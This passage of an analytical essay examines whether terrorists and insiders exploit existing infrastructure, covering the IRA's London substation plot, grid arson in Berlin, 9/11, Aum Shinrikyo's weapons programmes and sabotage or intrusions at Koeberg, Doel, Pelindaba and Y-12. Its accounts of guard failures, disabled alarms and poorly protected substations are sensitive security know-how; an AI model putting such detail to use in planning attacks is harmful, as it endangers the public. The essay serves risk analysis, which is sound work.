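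The defence based its argument on the missing explosives. Gerard Hanratty, the team's leader, told the court that the bombs would have been fakes. Bennetto (1997), in *IRA 'planned sugar bomb hoax on capital'*, reports his claim that the electricity company would have had to switch off the power while experts dealt with them, blacking out London for about a day and a half. The jury did not believe him. Crawley later told the BBC that "we were going to knock out the power supply", which fits a hoax as well as a bombing. Even by Hanratty's account, the team wanted to black out the whole city.

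The IRA probably did not want a massacre. The Court of Appeal cut the sentence of one member, Patrick Martin, to 28 years because death and injury, though a likely by-product, were not the plan's "primary object", according to The Irish Times' *Jail term of IRA man reduced by seven years*. The IRA had ended its ceasefire that February to force the admission of its political allies to peace talks. Crawley told Harnden (2026), in *A sniper team and the 'inside man'*, that he now thinks he and the others were "negotiating capital". If a long blackout of a capital city counts as major harm, the plan was a serious attempt to cause it.

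Police, rather than security at the substations, stopped the IRA's plan a week before the team was due to climb in. The tools the police seized included ladders and bolt cutters, so the team seems to have expected little more than fences.

That barrier was less dependable than the outcome suggests. The same forces had failed to stop lorry bombs in London's Docklands in February, which killed two people, and in Manchester in June, which injured more than 200. The substation team was already active by the time of the Manchester bombing. Andrew's *Since the Cold War*, a history on MI5's website, quotes a government report on the IRA's earlier bombing of London's financial district. The report credited "good intelligence, good policing and good luck" with preventing several more attacks of that size.

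Crawley believes that an informer betrayed his unit, because his interrogators' questions seemed to show inside knowledge. Harnden thinks it likely that informers had penetrated the IRA department that ran operations in England. If they are right, the plot failed partly because it needed an organisation, whose members could inform on it. Fear of surveillance may also have prevented other attacks. Harnden reports, from information supplied by a captured IRA man, that the group called off a bombing in Birmingham because its men thought they were being followed.

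### Attacks that reached the equipment

Other attackers have reached electrical equipment. In April 2013 gunmen shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. Grid operators avoided a major blackout by routing power around the site and asking other power stations to produce more. In December 2022 someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power in cold weather.

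The attack in Berlin on 3 January 2026 was a fire that destroyed high-voltage cables on a bridge over a canal. The figures in the table come from *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026), an account by the grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin.

| Attack | Customers without power | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | No major outage | 27 days for the substation |
| Moore County, 2022 | About 45,000 | About 4 days until power returned |
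| Berlin, 2026 | 45,400 households, 2,200 businesses | 100 hours with a temporary line, permanent repair due by the end of 2026 |

*Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, calls the blackout the city's longest since 1945 and counts 74 care homes among the places that lost power. Night temperatures fell to −10°C. *Thousands of Berliners lost power for days after climate activists struck* (Tanno, Shukla and Kappeler, 2026) reports that five hospitals switched to emergency generators and that an 83-year-old woman died during the outage, though police did not explain how she died.

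The Berlin fire did more harm than the most famous hack of a power grid. The 2015 hack in Ukraine cut off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, a loss of at most 1.35 million customer-hours. In Berlin, about 30,000 households still had no electricity on the Monday, two days after the fire, according to CBS News' *Berlin mayor calls left-wing arson attack behind massive power outage terrorism*. Those households alone had by then lost more than 1.4 million customer-hours.

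A left-wing group called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility. Groups using that name or similar ones had been attacking power, rail and communications cables since about 2011, so the police had missed many chances to catch them. Investigators had apparently identified suspects by July 2026 (Mandurino, 2026, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*). The group's statement is unclear about its aim. It said that it wanted to hurt the fossil fuel industry and that outages "were not the goal", but also that it had chosen rich districts to "cut the juice to the ruling class". It apologised to poorer residents.

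Germany had another series of attacks in September. One near Cologne knocked five generating units offline, according to Khaleej Times' *Germany power grid attacks* (2026). ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that police arrested a 48-year-old man after searching for several days. He had written letters against fossil fuels, and officials believed he had acted alone. A lone attacker has no accomplice to inform on him, which rules out much of what had worked against the IRA.

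A government spokesperson said the number of foiled or unsuccessful attempts showed that the country's security measures worked. This gives the measures too much credit, since a passer-by found one of the devices. According to *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks* (Wehrmann, 2026), the head of the municipal utilities' association said the infrastructure was vulnerable and an attack could come "anytime, anywhere", though he was also asking the state to take on more of the protection.

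Martin Braun of the Fraunhofer research organisation told The Insider (*Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany*, 2026) that deliberate attacks could black out single regions for a long time, but that a long national blackout would be far harder to cause. The known attacks fit that view. Substations and cables are poorly protected, and the main safeguard against blackouts is the rest of the grid, which can often supply an area by another route.

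The IRA had apparently understood this, because it picked six sites that together fed one city. Metcalf therefore doesn't refute the prosecution's claim that London would have been without power for months. That claim may still be exaggerated, since prosecutors had no reason to understate the danger and nobody has tested how quickly engineers could have improvised. An expert commission on the Berlin fire, however, found that the city had coped within days but was unprepared for anything bigger or longer, according to InternetUA's *Масштабний блекаут у Берліні визнали наслідком терористичного нападу* (2026).

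### September 11, 2001

Nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four flights from airports in the eastern United States on the morning of 11 September 2001. They flew two of the planes into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon near Washington. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, estimated in 2004 that the plot had cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000. Osama bin Laden, the group's leader, gave the higher figure himself and boasted, in a speech quoted in Gwern's *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, that every dollar had destroyed a million American dollars.

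The hijackers got past every barrier. A computer program had picked out eight of the 19 for extra checks, but at the time this affected only their checked luggage. The last barrier was the crew, whom US airlines trained to go along with a hijacker's demands, land the plane and leave the rest to the police or the army. The Commission found that these instructions suited the hijackers.

The rule was reasonable when the airlines adopted it. Hijackers had almost always wanted something they had to survive to benefit from, such as asylum or the release of prisoners, and the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. Resistance endangered everyone on board. But the rule did not protect passengers from hijackers who didn't want to land, and it let those hijackers take the controls.

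United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth plane, left about 25 minutes late. By the time the hijackers took it over at 9:28, both towers of the World Trade Center were burning. Passengers and crew phoned their families and colleagues, heard about the other planes, and worked out what their own hijackers intended. They voted to fight back and rushed the cockpit at 9:57. Six minutes later, the hijacker flying the plane crashed it into a field in Pennsylvania, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. The crash killed all 40 passengers and crew but nobody on the ground.

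So the cooperation rule lasted 71 minutes after the first plane hit. No new equipment ended it. The passengers on Flight 93 knew something that those on the earlier planes had not known, and a barrier appeared where there had been none. Airlines later fitted strong cockpit doors as well. (A locked door then helped a German pilot who crashed his own airliner.)

An adversary may be able to use a weakness of this kind only once, which gives some comfort, but a single use can be enough. Al-Qaeda planned four attacks for one morning, to take place at almost the same time, before anyone could react.

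September 11 is also the best evidence that the absence of a kind of attack doesn't prove there is good protection against it. By August 2001, terrorists had been hijacking airliners for more than 30 years and had never flown one into a city. This was because hardly any had tried, since hijackers before al-Qaeda's had other aims. The closest case was an Air France plane that Algerian militants seized in 1994 and may have meant to crash in Paris. French commandos stormed it on the ground in Marseille.

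### Nuclear plants and the Mosul Dam

Al-Qaeda considered attacking nuclear power plants, which would have been a worse target. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who proposed the September 11 attacks to bin Laden, first suggested hijacking ten planes, crashing nine into nuclear plants and other targets, and landing the tenth himself to give a speech. According to the 9/11 Commission, al-Qaeda's leaders doubted that such a large and complicated plan would work.

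The idea came up again in July 2001. Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, told the plot's coordinator, Ramzi Binalshibh, that he was considering a nuclear plant he had seen on practice flights near New York as a target. The Commission reports that the other pilots disliked the idea because they thought restricted airspace would prevent them from scouting the site and make the plane more likely to be shot down. Al-Qaeda's leaders had not approved the target, and it had no particular symbolic value.

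Mohammed and Binalshibh gave a different reason to Yosri Fouda, an Al Jazeera journalist who interviewed them in 2002 while they were in hiding. They said they had dropped nuclear plants as targets for the time being because they feared the attack would get out of control.

Neither account is very reliable. The Commission relied on reports of interrogations, some of them brutal, and its staff could not question the prisoners themselves. The interview gave two wanted men a chance to seem both merciful and menacing. If the Commission's version is right, the airspace restriction deterred the pilots mainly because they believed it would be enforced, since no fighter jet stopped any of the four planes that day. The lack of symbolic value had nothing to do with protection. If what the two men told Fouda is true, al-Qaeda showed some restraint even while planning to kill thousands, but that restraint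 was provisional.

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that overran much of Iraq in 2014, captured the Mosul Dam on 7 August that year but didn't destroy it. Kurdish and Iraqi forces, with American air support, retook it about ten days later. The dam stands on rock that dissolves in water, and engineers have to keep filling the gaps with cement. In 2016 the US embassy in Baghdad warned that a collapse could kill between 500,000 and 1.5 million people along the Tigris. The most common explanation for why the group left the dam standing is that the flood would have hit Mosul first, a city the group ruled and taxed. The group also wanted the dam's electricity and the prestige of running a state, and it may have lacked the explosives or the time to breach so large a structure. Scruples are an unlikely explanation, because the group had used a smaller dam near Fallujah to flood farmland and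 villages in spring 2014.

### Why terrorists rarely choose such targets

Groups that depend on supporters have a reason to avoid mass death. Crawley recalled thinking the Manchester bomb was a good operation because it did a lot of economic damage with "nobody killed". Vulkangruppe's apology to poorer Berliners suggests a similar concern. The Islamic State would have drowned its own taxpayers. This explanation is strongest when the victims would include people the group claims to represent, and weak for al-Qaeda, whose potential supporters lived far from New York.

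Habit matters too. Harnden writes that the IRA tended to stick to what had worked before, which was the lorry bomb. *Overlooking the obvious*, a 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, points out that terrorists kill thousands of people a year with ordinary guns and explosives, and that many attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics. A group that struggles with a simple bomb is unlikely to attack a chemical plant, because it would first have to learn how the plant works. Al-Qaeda did make that kind of effort for September 11, when it sent men to flying school.

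The pseudonymous essayist Gwern offers a more basic explanation in *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, which is that killing is not what matters most to terrorists. The argument starts from the principle that what people do well sometimes reveals what they want. Most terrorist attacks kill nobody. In a database of more than 19,000 attacks between 1968 and 2004, only 35 percent injured even one person. Lone killers with little money or preparation have often killed more people than trained groups with years to plan. Simpler and deadlier methods exist, but terrorists hardly ever use them.

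Gwern's *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* adopts the political scientist Max Abrahms's explanation that people join terrorist groups for friendship and belonging. On this view, a boring but deadly plan has little appeal because it would mean years of solitary work. The usual view is that people turn to terrorism when they expect the political gains to outweigh the drawbacks. *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists* (Schneier 2008) calls this the "strategic" model. Abrahms lists seven habits that do not fit it. For example, terrorist groups reject generous compromises, keep changing their demands, and fight rivals who have the same political programme. He also found that none of 28 well-known campaigns achieved its stated goals by attacking civilians.

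One objection is that Gwern judges terrorists by a goal they never had. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Terrorism is not about terror* prefers the view of the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt, who sees terrorism as propaganda. On this view, a spectacular attack makes sense even if a less dramatic one would kill more people. This fits September 11 well, including the hijackers' complaint that a nuclear plant lacked symbolic value.

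Gwern replies that a long series of random killings would frighten people more than a single spectacle. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people but, in Gwern's memory, at least doubled the fear that followed September 11. Abrahms also found that groups usually don't claim their attacks, which is odd if they want publicity. The reply is partly convincing, but an attack can frighten people without winning admirers, and a group that wants recruits may need an attack that those recruits can be proud of.

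The IRA is a difficult case for both sides. It never got a united Ireland, so by Abrahms's measure it failed. But according to Harnden, its bombs in England made the talks more urgent, and its political allies joined those talks. Most of its leaders then accepted a settlement that fell short of their stated goal, so they did not reject every compromise. The plan for the substations looks strategic in the ordinary sense, with a costly target, a deadline and a political purpose. Crawley complains that his leaders were more strategic than he knew.

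Gwern's explanation may be wrong, but if terrorists do pass over killings that no guard or fence prevents, whatever holds them back could also explain why they leave chemical plants and waterworks alone. This inference may not hold for a group that wants to cause one catastrophe but has no interest in many small killings.

A general lack of motive is less reassuring when fewer people are needed to cause a disaster. The forum post *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* argued that someone who simply wanted to hurt people might seize a powerful AI system. A commenter, citing Gwern's essays, replied that such people would already have better options than a mass shooting, and that since nobody sees them using those options, they are not worth worrying about. The author answered that individuals have had almost no opportunity to harm the whole world, so their failure to do so proves little,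 and that one person in eight billion might be enough.

The commenter has good evidence that such people are rare, but the author's argument requires only that a few exist. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that set out to kill on a vast scale, shows that a few do.

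## Aum Shinrikyo, a group that wanted mass death

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, set out in 1990 to hasten the end of the world. It had thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars and about five years before the police took serious action against it. It tried to spread disease, made nerve gas and looked for uranium, and its two deadliest attacks together killed about 20 people.

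Aum is one of the few cases that clearly separate restraint from lack of ability. Russia, China and the IRA all had something to lose from a massacre, so they may have chosen not to cause one. Aum wanted a massacre but killed far fewer people than it intended. However, it mostly tried to build its own weapons, so its failure is better evidence that such weapons are hard to make than that power stations and waterworks are well protected.

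### Beliefs, members and money

Shoko Asahara, a half-blind acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he predicted in 1985 an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it on by attacking people. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, when Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Asahara expected to emerge from the final war as a new Christ, according to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023).

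Bleek estimates that Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan in 1995, while the Los Angeles Times (2001) gives a peak membership of 12,000. A 1995 US Senate staff report, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, cites a Russian parliamentary committee's figures of 18,000 followers in Japan and 35,000 in Russia. Some of these counts probably include people who only attended classes. Estimates of Aum's assets range from $300 million to more than $1 billion. The Senate staff found it hard to explain why the group attracted so many educated people.

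Aum's leaders began killing gradually. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. About a dozen leaders carried out the group's crimes themselves, which made it hard for them to leave. Bleek finds little sign that moral inhibitions slowed the escalation from strangling one man to trying to poison a city.

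### The attacks of 1990 to 1995

In early 1990 members drove trucks around the Tokyo area spraying what they believed to be botulinum toxin, a very potent poison that certain bacteria make. Their targets included two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. (One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.)

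That autumn police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons laboratories, which the police did not know about. It resumed the biological work in 1992. Members travelled to Congo that October in search of the Ebola virus, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. In July 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of an eight-storey building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

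Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* describes how its first attempt, on the leader of a rival religious group, failed when the spraying equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. On 27 June 1994, Aum released sarin in the town of Matsumoto and killed seven people. The motive was a legal dispute rather than an apocalyptic goal. According to the Senate staff report on the FAS site, Aum's chief chemist told police that the targets were three judges who were about to rule on a fraud case against the group.

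The best-known attack came on 20 March 1995, when members released sarin in the Tokyo underground. A glossary that accompanies Bleek's article gives 12 dead and 1,039 injured, Zanders gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, and a newspaper column quoted by Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, gives 13 and 6,252. Thirteen is the better figure for the deaths, because the lower one probably leaves out a victim who died later. The injury counts differ much more, probably because some include everyone who went to a doctor that day and others only people with clear symptoms.

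Aum's search for nuclear material failed. The group bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium, and it tried to buy material for a bomb through its contacts in Russia. Members also spent days in an archive in Serbia studying Nikola Tesla's writings on machines that could cause earthquakes.

### Why so much of it failed

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues based *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) on interviews with leading members of the group, some of them on death row. They found that the group's biological programme had failed outright, while its chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack alone would suggest.

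Hands-on skill explained much of the difference. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, so he looked qualified, but he had little practice working with bacteria. Bleek calls this kind of skill tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work, much as they learn to ride a bicycle, and a manual is a poor substitute. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought that, for someone with suitable training, making chemical weapons was closer to following a recipe.

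Aum had many other educated members, but secrecy kept most of them from working on the problem. The leaders did the key work themselves, which made leaks less likely but limited the skills available. They also avoided the ordinary suppliers of bacteria for fear that an attack would be traced to them. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same trade-off between secrecy and skill. The IRA's plan for London illustrates the risk of leaks, since informers may have betrayed the team.

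Aum's strict hierarchy let Asahara start and fund a programme at once, but he gave control to people who were badly placed to judge whether it was working, and some of them overstated their progress. They were also in a hurry, and Bleek describes them as having short attention spans and little patience with technical problems. In 1993 Aum began producing anthrax bacteria on a large scale without evidence that its strain could make anyone ill.

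Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, tested a surviving liquid sample from Aum's rooftop release. All the bacteria they grew from it were identical to a strain used in Japan to vaccinate animals. They also searched in 1999 for people who might have caught anthrax from the release and found none. The wrong strain was probably not the only reason the attack failed, since the spraying was also ineffective.

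Analysts disagree about why Aum used a vaccine strain. Some blame incompetence. Others have suggested that the release was only a trial run, in which case the group had not yet tried to kill with anthrax, or that someone sabotaged it, in which case one person's restraint protected the city. Two leading members told Danzig and colleagues that the group knew it was a vaccine strain and planned to make it lethal by genetic engineering. Bleek thinks the group almost certainly could not have done this. The members' account fits Aum's habit of starting ambitious projects without the skill to finish them, but nobody has been able to check it with the head of the programme, who knew most and refused to be interviewed.

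The police had little power to stop Aum's weapons work, but they had a surprisingly large effect on it. They had evidence that Aum was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas. Strict laws protecting religious organisations also limited what they could do. Danzig and colleagues conclude that occasional police action, or merely the expectation of it, badly disrupted the work. The clearest example is from 1990, when Aum dismantled laboratories. Fear of the police delayed the group but did not change its aims.

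Time mattered because Aum learned from its mistakes. Danzig and colleagues stress its persistence, and they regard a terrorist group's failures as a warning that it may succeed later. Aum went from using a sarin sprayer that contaminated its own users to carrying out two deadly sarin attacks. By March 1995 an accident had shut down its main sarin plant. A researcher who spoke to the Los Angeles Times thought that the death toll would have been far higher "if Aum had been a bit more competent, and Japan a bit less lucky".

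That judgement is plausible for nerve gas but doubtful for germs. Bleek calls the biological failure overdetermined, meaning that several things went wrong and any one of them might have been enough to cause it, so solving one problem would probably not have saved the effort. According to a former leader, Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

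### Why Aum built its own weapons

Aum used the Tokyo underground as a crowded, enclosed place to release poison, and didn't use the trains themselves or their controls as weapons. Bleek's account and the summary findings of Danzig and colleagues mention no attempt to take over a power station, a waterworks or a chemical plant. Neither source explains why Aum didn't try this, or indicates whether Asahara ever considered it.

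Asahara's beliefs may be part of the reason. He wanted an apocalypse, and an explosion at a chemical plant would not have looked like one, however terrible it was for the nearest town. He and his followers were also fascinated by weapons in themselves. They dreamed of plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and wrote songs honouring sarin as a sacred object. When Asahara decided to have the lawyer killed, he asked his disciples for the most potent poison there was, and a group that starts by looking for that will end up in a laboratory.

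Practical reasons may have mattered as well. Aum had land, cash and scientists, so it could work in its own buildings with its own people. To misuse someone else's plant, it would have had to get in, learn how the equipment worked and avoid the staff. Guards and locks may have deterred the group, but no leading member is reported to have said so.

Aum's choice to work for years on its own weapons, rather than use a danger that already existed, probably saved lives. Al-Qaeda used hijacked airliners to kill more than 200 times as many people as died in the Tokyo attack, and it spent only a tiny fraction of what Aum held in assets. Because Aum never seriously tried to use an existing lever, its failure doesn't show that such levers are well protected.

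### How rare such groups are

Most terrorists don't want mass death, as Aum did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) points out that nationalist, separatist and Marxist groups can achieve their goals only if humanity survives, since the IRA could not have united Ireland by destroying the world. George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023) quotes Kallenborn making the same point, that terrorists "have constituencies and things they want to achieve".

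He and Ackerman take up the few exceptions in their article on whether terrorists could destroy humanity. Like Bostrom, they think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would like to. The reassuring part of their argument is that one person can rarely do it alone. A group is more capable, but its members must share the aim, and few ideologies could lead a whole group to want the end of humanity or of civilisation. They name three candidates:

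- Some religious or quasi-religious groups believe that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Aum belongs here.
- Extreme environmentalists may want to remove humans to save other species. In the 1970s a group in Chicago called RISE hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries.
- A philosophical view that cares only about reducing suffering could imply that ending all life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

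Terrorists who want to end humanity also need a way to do it, and the two authors describe three pathways they might use.

| Pathway | What the terrorists do | What makes it unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | Cause the catastrophe directly, or provoke others into causing it | Needs extraordinary skill and resources |
| Existential spoiler | Sabotage an effort to prevent a catastrophe, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid | Works only if that catastrophe is already close |
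| Systemic harm | Commit an ordinary attack that leaves the world less able to deal with other dangers, without intending this | Depends on a long chain of circumstances |

Terrorists will not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, so they would have to make states use theirs, either by interfering with the systems that control the weapons or by tricking one government into blaming another. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this an indirect attack and consider it highly uncertain even for a capable group, because political leaders would have to react just as the terrorists wanted. It is the largest conceivable misuse of a destructive lever, and Aum's hope of setting off a world war partly resembled it.

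They conclude that the likelihood of terrorists ending humanity or causing a global collapse of civilisation is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term, though advances in technology, including AI, may lower the barriers. This is a judgement rather than a numerical estimate, and they describe their ranking of the pathways as preliminary. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would fall far short of either outcome, and the motive to cause one may be less rare.

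Forecasts of smaller disasters have also been too gloomy so far. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after Aum's attacks, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Nothing on the scale they feared had happened when the review appeared, about 25 years after Aum's campaign. This is some evidence that people rarely have both the motive and the ability, though it doesn't show which of the two is usually missing.

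### What one failure can prove

Aum was an organised group that wanted mass death and acted on that aim for years. Its failure to produce a working biological weapon shows that money, scientists and bad intentions are not always enough to make one.

Aum's failure is much weaker evidence about what the next such group would achieve. The glossary that accompanies Bleek's article counts six biological attacks, all of which failed. Even if each attack had an independent 39 percent chance of working, all six would still fail about one time in 20. And the attacks were not independent, since the same few people made them and repeated some mistakes. If one cause, such as the lack of hands-on skill, explains all six failures, they provide little more evidence than a single failure would.

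Kallenborn and Ackerman add that failed attempts may be a biased sample, because a group that succeeded might not resemble the ones that failed. Aum was unusual even among violent groups, and Bleek warns against generalising from so strange a case. Some of its weaknesses, such as a leader whom nobody dared to contradict, may be common in groups that want to end the world. Others may have depended on who happened to join. If the leaders had included one experienced microbiologist, Aum might have had the hands-on skill it lacked, but the secrecy, haste and poor management would have remained.

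The record of what Aum did is also incomplete, although few terrorist weapons programmes are better documented. According to *Anthrax revisited*, Japanese police and intelligence uncovered only a small part of the biological programme, and only some of that evidence is public. Danzig and colleagues acknowledge gaps even after years of research and long interviews. They think judging Aum's abilities at the time would have been much harder, and that a partly correct picture would probably have been misleading.

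## Insiders and intruders at nuclear sites and elsewhere

An outside group such as Aum Shinrikyo would first have to break into a power station. An insider, meaning someone who misuses authorised access, already knows the equipment and works alongside the staff. Insider cases therefore show how much protection remains when access is no obstacle.

Insiders have been the main culprits at nuclear sites. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. It also cites a study by the American nuclear regulator, which counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980 and attributed most of them to insiders. Yet no saboteur is known to have caused a major release of radiation from a nuclear power plant.

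### The bombs at Koeberg

In December 1982 four bombs exploded at Koeberg, a nuclear power station near Cape Town that was almost ready to start up. Rodney Wilkinson, a draughtsman who worked there, had planted them for the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting white minority rule.

Nobody checked Wilkinson's background when he got the job. According to *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015), a check would have shown that he opposed nuclear power and had deserted from the army. After 18 months he stole a set of building plans and took them to the ANC in Zimbabwe. The ANC suspected a trap, so it vetted him and had Soviet and Western scientists confirm that the plans were genuine. Then it asked him to carry out the attack himself, and he went back to his old job.

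The plant had tightened its security that year, after two men got within a few metres of a reactor. Wilkinson still brought four limpet mines (explosive charges that attach to metal) through the perimeter fence and kept them in his desk drawer. He placed them on the heads of the two reactors and under the control rooms, and left the country before they went off. The explosions caused about 500 million rand in damage, and the plant started up 18 months late.

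The bombs released no radiation because the reactors had never run. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, and the dangerous substances build up in it once a reactor is operating. The fuel was already on site, but out of reach of the bombs.

Wilkinson says he chose the timing for this reason. Daily Maverick quotes him as saying that the attack "had to be done safely before the startup", and he set the fuses for a Saturday, when the plant would be almost empty. He called the bombing "armed propaganda" in an interview for South African History Online's *MK Special Operations Unit Project*, but warned that he might be remembering the story as others had told it. His actions are mostly consistent with his account, but the last bomb exploded almost 24 hours after the first and could have killed anyone who had gone in to inspect the damage.

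Attacking before the start-up was also easier. About 5,000 people were working on the site, and a government minister said this made watertight security very difficult. Someone who wanted to release radiation would have had to wait until the reactor was running, when fewer people could get near it. It is also unclear whether the mines could have broken open a reactor vessel. So Koeberg is good evidence that Wilkinson held back, but weaker evidence that he could have caused a nuclear disaster.

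### An oil valve at Doel

On 5 August 2014 someone opened a valve by hand at Doel 4, a reactor near Antwerp in Belgium. The valve is meant to drain oil from the steam turbine quickly in a fire. The saboteur also turned round the sign on the valve so that it still read "closed", according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that 65,000 litres of lubricating oil ran out in 37 minutes. Without oil, the turbine seized up.

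The reactor was out of service for about four and a half months, until 19 December. An early estimate put the repairs at €30 million, and BRF puts the combined cost of repairs and lost production at nearly €140 million. No radiation escaped because the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the plant shut down automatically, as Petro Rabigh later did.

Investigators concluded that an employee or contractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had opened the valve, but they never found out who. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that no cameras covered the valve. The badge system also let so many people into the area that the police had too many possible suspects. They closed the case in 2022.

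The motive is unknown too. A senior Belgian security official said early on that investigators were concentrating on terrorism. Alex Polfliet, an energy expert, notes in a 2024 book that two Doel workers had left in 2012 to join the Islamic State in Syria, and that the plant dismissed several employees over security concerns after the sabotage (60, according to BRF). But nobody claimed responsibility, and someone had tampered with pumps in the weeks before, which might suggest a worker with a grudge. An insider who knew what that valve did probably also knew that opening it would wreck an expensive machine without releasing radiation. If so, the saboteur wanted to hurt the company rather than the people of Antwerp.

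### Intruders at two uranium stores

Outsiders have broken into Pelindaba in South Africa and Y-12 in Tennessee. Both sites store highly enriched uranium, the material a terrorist group would most want for a nuclear bomb.

Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four armed men cut through Pelindaba's electrified fence. The Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba* reports that one of them went straight to an electrical box, got past its anti-tampering device and switched off some of the alarms. A second group cut the fence elsewhere at about the same time. The first group walked uphill to the emergency control centre and used a ladder from a fire engine to climb in.

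The supervisor scheduled to be on duty there used a wheelchair. He had swapped shifts with a colleague to go to a party, and she had brought her dog and her fiancé, an off-duty firefighter. The dog barked and she phoned for help. Her fiancé fought the intruders. They shot him in the chest and fled, but he survived.

The Center for Public Integrity found that guards never confronted either group. Its investigation was later and more detailed than the CBS News report, according to which guards had driven both groups off. The operator suspended six security officials, and two guards who should have been watching the cameras lost their jobs.

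The South African government called the raid a routine burglary. A private investigator hired by the operator's chief executive disagreed, concluding in an unpublished report that the raiders had special training and inside help and were probably after the uranium. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency found "no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under any threat", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in*, but the South African government had to approve their statement before publication. Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* also reports a suspicion of Chinese espionage.

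The raiders probably had inside help, because they knew where the alarms were and how to disable them. Their aim is much less clear, since no account places them at the uranium vault. A former American intelligence official said they could have taken the uranium if they had been more determined, while Waldo Stumpf, a former head of South Africa's nuclear programme, said nobody could get into the vault without permission. The raid didn't test either claim, but it showed that the outer barriers could fail completely and that a last-minute change of shift could matter more than the guards.

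Y-12 stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on 28 July that year, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through three fences and reached the wall of the storage building. They poured blood on the wall and hammered on it.

The alarms worked, but the guards did not respond properly. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) lists what went wrong:

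- One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Another officer pointed a camera at the activists and failed to notice them on the screen.
- A fixed camera that covered that part of the fence had been broken for about six months.
- Guards heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work.
- The first officer to arrive did not notice the activists until they walked up to his car and surrendered.

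According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had grown tired of checking them. Before the break-in, officials regarded Y-12 as one of the best-performing sites of its kind. They had relied on misleading ratings before. In 2004 the inspector general found that the guards' managers had told them about mock attacks up to three weeks in advance, including which buildings the attackers would target. The guards had earned excellent scores, and the contractor had collected $2.2 million in bonuses.

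After the break-in, the government spent $50 million on new security systems. *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the American watchdog group POGO, says that the guards and sensors still did not work together properly.

The activists never tried to enter the building, so the break-in did not test its walls or the armed guards inside. Guards might also have responded faster to an armed gang once somebody saw it. But the site's detection and first response failed against three people with simple tools and no wish to hide for long. They had come to protest, and nothing the guards did beforehand would have distinguished them from people who had come for the uranium.

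### Insiders who did the harm they intended

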